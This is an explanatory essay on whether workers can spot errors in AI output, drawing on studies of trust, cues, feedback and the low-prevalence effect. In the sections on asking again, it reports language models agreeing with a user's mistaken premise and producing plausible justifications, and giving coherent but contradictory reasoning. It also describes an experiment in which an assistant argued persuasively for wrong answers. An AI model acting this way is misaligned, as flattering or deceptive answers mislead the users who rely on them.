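Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a possible reason for the disagreement. They gave 200 people AI advice about prices and showed half of them which features had influenced it. They counted how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. The explanations directly reduced such mistakes, presumably by helping people notice bad advice. But they also made the AI seem more transparent, which increased trust in its competence and led people to see it as more responsible for the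 decision. Both changes were associated with more mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the roles of trust and responsibility are less certain than if the experiment had tested them directly.

Giving the checker an AI assistant can backfire in a similar way. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers. They were right 62.5 percent of the time alone, and 61.7 or 64.5 percent of the time with an AI assistant, depending on which of two assistants they used. But people alone caught 36.7 percent of the AI's mistakes, while people with assistance caught only 20.6 percent, though they did better on the answers that were right. An employer who tests such an assistant should therefore count missed errors separately from overall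 accuracy.

### AI that declines to answer

Developers can also build tools that withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call *AI abstention*. If abstention worked perfectly, the manager could use every answer the tool gave her without judging which ones to trust.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to an AI tool that sometimes withholds advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The researchers told the other group that its AI would give advice only when its input was useful, then picked two decisions at random on which it gave none. Both groups received sound advice on the last two decisions.

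Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance of that advice from 38.2 to 53.3 percent. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, and that occasional abstention gives them a rest. Another possible reason is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes recommended swapping a good option for an equally good one, which may have annoyed people who knew the subject.

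The AI's advice in this experiment was never wrong, but accepting it improved a decision only if the person's first choice was poor. Otherwise, the person swapped one good option for another. With a fallible tool, people might assume that every answer had already passed the tool's own check. The manager would still need to know how often the tool is wrong when it does answer.

### Signals that direct attention

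A tool can also flag something important without recommending what to do about it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games, a chess program showed players the best move at critical moments. In other games, it only marked those moments as critical.

Both kinds of help were better than none. Showing players the best move helped more at that moment, but they played worse and more slowly afterwards. Players who were only alerted that a moment mattered thought harder and played better afterwards. For experts, the alerts provided over 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players gained less, because knowing that a moment matters is of limited use to someone who can't find a good move. Poulidis and colleagues warn that alerts require time and concentration, so a direct recommendation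 may be better in an emergency.

Chess programs are extremely accurate, and they were evaluating the players' decisions, not detecting their own errors. A contract tool that has misread a clause may not detect the mistake. It could more easily mark the statements that would be expensive to get wrong, such as the late-delivery charges, and link each one to its source page. The manager would also need to look at some unmarked passages, or she might assume the tool had found no problems in them.

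### What an employer can fix

Feigh argues that if workers remain accountable for AI-assisted work, employers must give them the time, training and authority to verify it. Time is the simplest to provide. If checking a contract summary properly takes 12 minutes, a manager who handles five a day needs an hour a day to check them. She is unlikely to find that hour by herself, because many workers say their employers have expected more from them since AI tools arrived.

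Someone also has to care about the result. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper about why service workers failed to check AI-generated content. The main reason was that no one was paying attention to the errors. Better intuition would not help those workers much, but having a supervisor review a few outputs a week might.

An employer is also better placed to consider the extra work that a busy worker passes on to colleagues. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey in which 40 percent of US workers said that a colleague had sent them polished but useless AI content in the past month. Recipients estimated that each case took almost two hours to sort out. Even if it took only half an hour, that would justify a check of several minutes, which the sender has little personal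 reason to make.

*AI Debt* proposes ways to make such checks routine. A team could agree on what has to happen before a document counts as finished, or require a review before it goes to a client. Software could test every citation automatically, which would catch invented court cases even when the lawyer is tired. These proposals come from a conceptual framework, so they still need testing, and fixed rules have drawbacks. A standard 12-minute check is too long for a routine renewal and too short for an unusual contract, and it may target the wrong errors once the tool is updated.

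Setting these rules well requires knowing how often the tool is right, and an employer is clearly better placed than any one worker to find out. One manager learns very little from four random checks, but if 20 managers each check four random outputs of the same kind and share the results, they have a sample of 80. A tool that is right 88% of the time would make about ten errors in that sample, and one that is right 98% of the time would make about two.

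## Can people tell a wrong answer at a glance?

An employer may find that a tool is right 88 percent of the time, but the account manager can't tell from that figure which 12 outputs in 100 are wrong. To spot them quickly, she needs valid cues. These might be the wording of an output, the kind of task she gave the tool, or a conflict with something she already knows.

### How much readers learn from the text

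*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested what people can learn from the text alone. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some were exam questions and others were trivia. The researchers expected that most participants wouldn't know enough to answer the exam questions themselves and would have to rely on the explanation.

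The researchers measured sharpness with the *AUC*, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On the same questions, the models' internal confidence, the probability each model assigned to its own answer, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Users don't normally see this probability. So the models' calculations contained signs of error that readers couldn't find in the explanations.

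Suppose 10 of the account manager's 100 outputs are wrong, and she checks the 20 that seem most doubtful. The table shows roughly how many errors she would find if confidence in right outputs and confidence in wrong ones followed bell curves of the same width.

| How she picks 20 outputs to check | AUC | Errors among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 2 |
| By her impression, if she is like these readers | 0.60 | About 3 |
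| By the model's internal confidence | 0.75 to 0.78 | About 5 |

She would find only one more error by going on her impression than by picking at random. With the costs of the 40-minute report, she would do better to check everything.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to see.

### Length and tone

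Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations of different lengths. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated how sure the model was but gave no reasons.

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. People were less confident in an answer if the explanation began by expressing doubt. This helps only if the model sounds unsure about the answers it is likely to get wrong. To estimate what would happen if developers made models do this, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Calibration and sharpness both improved. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because recognising a doubtful answer is easier than finding a better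 one.

A confident tone can also hide mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a pictured situation and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in some of the reasoning and asked each person whether it contained one. People reported an error 50 percent of the time when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps", but only 41 percent of the time when it used words like "definitely". These figures include some sound reasoning, but the effect was strongest when the reasoning skipped a step.

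### Errors that show and errors that don't

Some errors are much easier to see than others. Here is how often people in the same experiment reported an error:

| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A missing step or fact | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

Contradictions are easier to notice than omissions because they appear in the text. People also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound reasoning, so the 39 percent figure overstates how well they detect real errors.

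These people had two advantages over most workers. They were looking for an error because the researchers had asked them to. They could also compare the reasoning with the picture in front of them, whereas a lawyer reading an invented citation has nothing to compare it with.

Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models, with no errors planted in it, and found that omissions were the most common fault. The account manager's worry about a missing penalty clause is therefore reasonable, and a quick read of the summary is a poor way to check for one.

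### Citations and warmth

Answers that mention research or experts can seem well supported, but they often give the reader no link to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a person replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. The chatbots appealed to an outside authority in about 32 percent of these answers, but gave a web address in only 1.3 percent. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely to include an address than other answers. The software that detected these appeals made quite a few mistakes, and the saved records may have lost some links, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap.

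Real sources seem to help. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources. The researchers think this is because sources make checking easier. Explanations, by contrast, could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Many people don't open the links in a chatbot's answer, and an unopened link is weak evidence that the answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each. The answers came with working links, and three of them were wrong. People were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

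The same experiment tested warmth by giving half of the participants a chatbot that stated the same facts but began every answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds that people chose it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. When the answer was right, warmth raised the odds by almost as much, although that result could be due to chance. So warmth probably makes people agree more in general, which doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

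### The kind of task

The kind of task can be a much better cue than the wording. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how unevenly AI agents perform on the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

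Suppose a researcher gives the agents equal numbers of these two tasks and trusts the monitoring more than the code. Counting ties as half, that rule would have an AUC of 0.77 without the researcher reading any of the output. Most pairs of tasks would differ less than these two, so the rule would usually do worse.

Products also differ on the same task. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on an October test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Overall, 14 percent of their answers about the practical details of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable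 results on the ordinary website.

These rates would be hard to guess in advance. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time on average. Claude scored no better than that average on voting details, even though questions about voting deadlines seem simpler than questions about propaganda. The two tests aren't directly comparable.

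### Guessing where a tool will succeed

Most workers have no such figures, so they have to guess from the few results they have seen. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. People saw what a model got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. Their guesses followed consistent patterns, but the models didn't always succeed where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

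This can happen as in an invented example where a manager has a weak tool that fails at most things. She trusts it with only ten simple jobs, and it does all of them well. A stronger tool then impresses her by comparing two long contracts. She assumes it can also do 40 other jobs that would be easy for anyone who could compare the contracts, such as counting the late deliveries in a table. If it gets five of the 50 jobs wrong, it is right on 90 percent of the work she gives it, compared with 100 percent for the weak tool.

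Later research gives little reason to think people have got better at these guesses. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared how carefully people examine different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether they look harder at the riskier kinds. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. But in one of the studies, people caught more errors in all three areas covered when they had a description of where the system tended to fail.

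In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers chose at random which answers would be wrong, so a question's topic couldn't have helped anyone spot them. It might help in real work, where chatbots make more errors on some topics than others.

Knowledge of a tool's weak points also goes out of date. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but they found that current models could answer most of them, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves.

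### What the reader already knows

An output may look normal but still conflict with something the reader knows, and that conflict can help the reader spot a mistake. In a face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people answered before they saw the AI's answer. The error rates imply that people disagreed with the AI on about 15 of every 100 pairs of photographs, and that those 15 pairs contained about three quarters of the AI's mistakes. Using disagreement to detect mistakes therefore gives an AUC of about 0.82, though the AI made too few mistakes in this experiment for the figure to be precise.

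Most people are fairly good at comparing faces, but the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues knew much less about the exam questions. After estimating whether the model was right, they answered each question themselves, and 82 percent of the time they chose the same answer as the model. When they chose differently, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. The model was right on about half of the questions overall, so people's doubts pointed to its weaker answers, but their own answers were right even less often. When the account manager doubts the output on an unfamiliar subject, she should therefore check it rather than replace it with her own guess.

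Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. This may be because the researchers chose common misconceptions as the wrong answers. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot said Asian elephants. Someone who vaguely remembers reading about elephants and mirrors might find that answer more convincing than someone who knows nothing about the subject.

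### Why agreement makes errors harder to notice

People are less likely to notice faulty reasoning if they agree with its conclusion. In the moral-judgement experiment, people who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the AI at 4.1 out of 7, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported the error rated theirs at 3.3.

One likely explanation is that people have a reason to look for a mistake when a conclusion seems wrong, but when it seems right, they may fill in a missing step without noticing. Finding an error may instead have made participants agree less, since they answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues caution that their results don't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention.

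Still, the manager should be careful with good news. If she reads in the summary that the supplier can't raise its prices, as she had hoped, she won't feel a need to check the contract.

### When people question an answer

In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied outside the laboratory, people asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the AI's answer, in 28.7 percent of exchanges. Features of the answer's wording, such as hedging and links, predicted this poorly, with an AUC of 0.55. The topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

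Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, people questioned at least 70 percent of the answers. Conversations about technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as conversations about writing. People also differed in the study by Yazan and colleagues, where 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never did. Checking seems to depend more on the person and the task than on the answer. If people could easily recognise wrong answers, their checking would probably vary more from one answer to the next.

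The transcripts don't show whether people can tell a wrong answer at a glance, because Biswas and Lin didn't check whether the answers were right. They also don't show what people did outside the chat, so the other 71 percent of exchanges aren't evidence of carelessness. A worker who compared a figure with her own records and then moved on would count as accepting it, and someone who pasted the final answer into an email and never replied wouldn't be counted.

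### Asking again

If the manager doubts an output, she can ask the tool whether it is sure. This takes only seconds, but it is a weak test. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks, including summarising an article and planning a trip, and planted errors in the chatbot's answers. People who relied heavily on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the error anyway.

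A changed answer isn't good evidence that the first answer was wrong, either. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, explains that models often agree with a user's mistaken premise, then produce a plausible justification, even when they have the correct information internally. So if the manager suggests that the notice period is 30 days and the tool changes its answer to agree, its first answer may still have been right.

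Turning the question around is a better test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Either argument might convince someone who saw only that one. The manager could ask in one conversation whether supplier A charges more than supplier B, and in another whether B charges more than A. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

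Models often repeat the same mistakes. Park and colleagues asked a model five times whether each piece of reasoning contained an error. The model identified omissions in 28 percent of its attempts, and it caught 42 percent of the omissions at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have caught about 81 percent, but it kept missing the same ones.

A more specific question helped more than repetition. The model caught 31 percent of omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79 percent when given a description of the kinds of error to look for, without raising more false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90 percent but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. The manager would probably learn more by asking what the summary leaves out of the contract than by asking whether the summary is correct.

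### Asking a second model

Asking a different model avoids some repeated mistakes, but not all. Both models may have learned from the same texts or found the same misleading web page, or the manager may have given both an outdated draft of the contract.

Suppose two tools are each right 90 times in 100, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer.

| | Their mistakes are unrelated | They share half of their mistakes |
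|---|---|---|
| Outputs on which they agree | 82 | 90 |
| How often the first tool is right when they agree | 99% | 94% |
| Outputs on which they disagree | 18 | 10 |
| How often the first tool is right when they disagree | 50% | 50% |

Disagreement is a strong warning in both columns, because it lowers the chance that the first tool is right from 90 percent to 50 percent. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tools share fewer mistakes. For the 40-minute report, the accept threshold was 96.25 percent, so agreement would justify using the output unchecked only if the tools' mistakes were largely unrelated.

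Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted more AI sources gave more right answers overall, but when the first chatbot was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The other AI tools may have made the same mistakes, since the researchers had taken the wrong answers from misleading search results that those tools could also find. People decided for themselves whether to consult another source, so the experiment can't establish whether doing so made their answers more accurate.

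### The cues in order of evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports using each cue to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The order is approximate because the studies used different tasks.

| Rank | Cue | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A contradiction within the output, or with a document at hand | Most people notice it, and it nearly always means that something is wrong. Many wrong outputs contain no contradiction. |
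| 2 | A measured success rate for this tool on this kind of task | The differences can be very large. People guess them badly, and they change when the tool does. |
| 3 | Disagreement with an answer formed beforehand | It worked well for faces, but it is much weaker when the reader doesn't know the subject. |
| 4 | Disagreement between two models, or between answers to a question and its reverse | The logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence from people at work. |
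| 5 | Hedged wording | It helps if the developer has matched it to the model's internal confidence, which users usually can't tell. |
| 6 | A citation that nobody has opened | It makes a check easier but is weak evidence by itself. |
| 7 | Length, a confident tone or warmth | Experiments show that these affect people's judgement without helping them tell right from wrong. |

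## Does everyday use teach people when to trust?

Few workers have a measured success rate for their AI tools, so most have to learn from use which jobs a tool does well. The account manager may read 200 AI summaries in a year, but she will learn to recognise the bad ones only if she finds out which ones were bad. Kahneman and Klein list this opportunity to learn as one of two conditions for skilled intuition.

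### Five conversations with an AI assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn from using an AI assistant, with and without feedback. People first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. One was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. People got about half right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

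The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth conversation.

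| Experiment | How sure people were beforehand | Saw correct answers | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Very sure | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Very sure | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Very sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who saw the correct answers followed the helpful assistants far more than the unhelpful ones, while people who didn't see the answers learned nothing that changed their behaviour. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48 percent of the people who didn't see the answers, compared with 38 percent for one that had been right four times. That difference could be due to chance.

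Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI begins high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In the first conversation of their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50 percent. In the first experiment, the success rate of an assistant that was right half the time fell from 77 to 54 percent over the first four conversations. Success rates showed no systematic change in the second experiment, where people got no feedback. Good results may also build some trust. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant did much better among people who had seen that it was right.

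That last result also shows that the feedback had taught people that the assistant was usually right, but not how to notice when it was wrong. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong, and the people it persuaded had started out about 95 percent sure of the right answer. In the fourth experiment, the assistant's last answer was right half the time. It persuaded 78 percent of people when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading a model's explanations.

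People without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed when it argued for the right answer, but only 48 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people who had rejected its wrong answers didn't become more sceptical of the assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Their caution was reasonable, because 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

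In some ways these experiments make learning look harder than it is at work. The questions were difficult, nobody earned anything for a right answer, and people had only five short conversations in a single session. The assistant was also meant to win an argument, unlike a tool that misreads a contract. But the feedback was immediate and clear, which made learning easier, and an assistant that is wrong every time should be much easier to catch than one that is wrong once in 50.

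### Learning about an adviser without feedback

Older research found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without ever learning the right answers. One such study, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. According to Jones and colleagues, people in this research estimated the dates of historical events and received advice as a best guess with a range around it. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the subject, and a range of several centuries suggests the same. When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong answer can't be so obviously far off.

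People can also learn how much to trust an adviser from how often the adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 volunteers to decide 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots. After most decisions, the volunteer heard from one of four recorded advisers and could then revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual decisions. Both groups gave more weight to the more accurate advisers.

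Agreement is a useful clue because two people who are usually right will usually agree. As Jaquiery explains in *Psychology of advisor choice*, two people who were always right would agree every time. Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated. When there are two possible answers, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

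chance of agreeing = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

| How often the person is right alone | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

A person who is only guessing between two options agrees with every adviser half the time, so agreement teaches them nothing about which adviser is better. If the person is right 70 percent of the time, roughly the level in the dots experiment, the better adviser agrees with them slightly more often. After 100 decisions with each adviser, as in that experiment, there is about a seven in eight chance that the better one will have agreed more often. After five decisions with each, comparing agreement is little better than a coin toss for identifying the better adviser. People can learn faster if they give more weight to agreement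 on decisions they feel sure about, and Pescetelli and Yeung's results fit that strategy.

This explains much of the contrast with the AI experiments, because Jones and colleagues had deliberately removed the clue. In the first four conversations, people had been right on two of the four questions, and every assistant agreed with them exactly twice, whatever its record. Four conversations also gave people very little to learn from. The assistant's skill at arguing may have hidden its mistakes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some people in the third experiment saw only the assistant's answer, with no conversation, and without feedback they didn't learn to tell good assistants from bad ones either.

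Agreement is misleading when a person and an adviser make the same mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, one adviser was right only 60 percent of the time but agreed with volunteers 80 percent of the time, because it backed most of their errors. Another was right 80 percent of the time but agreed only 60 percent. Without feedback, volunteers' trust ratings depended on how often advisers agreed with them, not on how often the advisers were right. With feedback, accuracy mattered more, but volunteers still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

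The account manager could therefore learn something about her tool from contracts she already knows well, but much less from contracts on unfamiliar subjects. She should also leave her own answer out of her question, because the tool may otherwise simply agree with it.

### Why offices give poor feedback

People at work get no automatic signal when an AI answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask AI about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors themselves. Other evidence of whether an answer was right may come late, as with career advice, or never, as with advice about a disagreement between colleagues. It may also be hard to interpret. If a manager sends a client an AI-drafted proposal and the client chooses another supplier, the reason may have been the draft or the price.

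Evidence of an error can also reach someone other than the person who used the AI. A bookkeeper who spots a wrong total in the manager's spreadsheet may just correct it, and a client who gets a confusing email may phone someone else. The manager hears nothing in either case, just as she hears nothing when an output is right, so she is likely to count these errors as successes.

She therefore learns slowly. Suppose she gets 50 outputs a week, 2 percent of them are wrong, and she checks a fifth of them, chosen at random. One output a week is wrong, and she has a one in five chance of checking it, so she checks a wrong output about once every five weeks. She has about a one in three chance of checking no wrong outputs in her first five weeks.

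Examining a wrong output isn't the same as noticing the error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed messages to patients that an AI had drafted. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. If the manager's checks catch three errors in ten, her year looks like this:

| | In 50 working weeks |
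|---|---|
| Outputs she receives | 2,500 |
| Outputs that are wrong | 50 |
| Outputs she checks | 500 |
| Wrong outputs among those she checks | 10 |
| Errors she notices | 3 |

If she counts everything else as a success, she'll think the tool is right 99.9 percent of the time. Even if she counts only the outputs she checked, she'll put it at 99.4 percent. The real figure is 98 percent, so on a task with an accept threshold of 99 percent, she would wrongly stop checking.

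Three errors are also too few to reveal a pattern. One might be a wrong date in an email, another a broken formula and the third a missing clause. She can't tell from one missing clause whether her tool often leaves clauses out or did so only once.

Everyday use is better at revealing large changes. If an update made the tool wrong 12 percent of the time, she would notice an error about every three weeks instead of every four months, even with the same weak checks. She could reasonably conclude that something had changed, but she still wouldn't know which outputs to doubt.

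Noticing an error may not make people careful for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the result of the previous round didn't correct their overconfidence.

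### Why people miss rare errors

Feigh's comparison with airport security suggested that errors become harder to catch as a tool improves. Psychologists have found a *prevalence effect* in *visual search*, the task of finding an object among others: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

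Experience doesn't protect people from the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, and it is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy mixed in short bursts of images with frequent targets and told people whether they were right, but it also caused more false alarms.

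The best summary of this research is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying one was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker than the reported average.

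Wandering attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of images. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to people thinking about something else. Both explanations could be right, since someone who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate.

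It is partly sensible to need more evidence for something rare. If nearly all of the manager's summaries are right, an odd phrase in one of them is more likely to be harmless. A more accurate tool can also let fewer errors through in total, even though the person checking it catches a smaller share of them. By the classic experiment's figures, people would miss an average of 3.5 targets in 100 images with 50 targets, and 0.3 in 100 images with one target.

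Feedback makes the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A manager who gets accurate feedback on a reliable tool may therefore learn, correctly, that it is rarely wrong and become less likely to notice when it is. The effect may be weaker without feedback, since in experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells it appeared only when people got feedback.

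*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the prevalence effect applies to AI errors. People looked for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. The AI was right on 50 to 95 percent of the images, depending on the group, and nobody got feedback.

More accurate AI improved people's overall results. But when the AI put its box around the wrong shape in an image with no T, people with the 95 percent accurate AI were less likely to notice than people with the 50 percent accurate one. This error should have been easy to catch, because they only had to look inside the box. The evidence isn't strong. Each person with the most accurate AI saw only two such errors, and a later experiment with AI that was 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate found a similar trend that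 could have been due to chance.

People also did worse with AI than they did alone when it failed to mark a T that was there. They found about 74 percent of the Ts without AI, but fewer than 70 percent of the Ts the AI missed, whatever its overall accuracy. These are errors of omission, like overlooking a clause that a contract tool didn't flag.

Knowing the tool's real accuracy seemed to help people catch its errors. In the group whose AI was right half the time, people who estimated its accuracy correctly were right on 85 percent of the images the AI got wrong, compared with 67 percent for people who overestimated it. This doesn't prove that telling people a tool's accuracy would improve their checking, because people who searched more carefully may have both found more errors and made better estimates. But the result does show that some people can estimate a tool's accuracy without feedback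 when the evidence is on the screen.

A second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people used to the same low rate of targets can make the same mistakes, so combining their answers removes fewer errors than an employer might expect. Two managers who have each seen hundreds of accurate summaries may both overlook the same missing clause.

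### How quickly different kinds of work give feedback

Learning when to trust the same tool can be easy on one task and almost impossible on another. The times below are rough estimates of how long a worker would usually take to find out that an output was wrong.

| Kind of work | When the worker finds out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code with automated tests | Seconds or minutes | Faults that the tests don't cover |
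| A spreadsheet that has to match the accounts | Minutes, or the end of the month | Errors in figures that nobody compares |
| A reply to a customer's question | Hours or days | Wrong answers that the customer believes |
| A sales forecast | Weeks or months | Whether the forecast was poor or the market changed |
| A summary of a contract | Months or years | Missing clauses that nobody happens to need |
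| A strategy memo | Years, if ever | How another strategy would have turned out |

Programmers are in the best position to learn when to trust AI output. Suppose a tool is wrong 2 percent of the time and a programmer runs tests that catch every error in its 50 weekly outputs. The programmer would see an average of one error a week, five times as many as appear in the outputs the manager examines. The programmer would also see each error while the request was still fresh, making its cause easier to work out. But tests cover only what someone thought to test. A programmer could become very good at predicting which code will fail the tests without learning anything about which code has a security flaw that will be discovered a year later.

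The manager can learn almost as quickly from her spreadsheets, provided she compares them with the accounts. She learns less from replies to customers, because she hears only about errors that somebody notices and complains about. She can eventually compare a sales forecast with actual sales, but a single quarter's result is weak evidence of the forecast's quality, because even a good forecast can be wrong.

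Feedback on contract summaries often comes too late to be useful. By the time someone discovers that a summary gave the wrong notice period, the employer may have replaced the tool, so the manager learns about a system she no longer uses. She can get faster feedback only by checking the contract herself.

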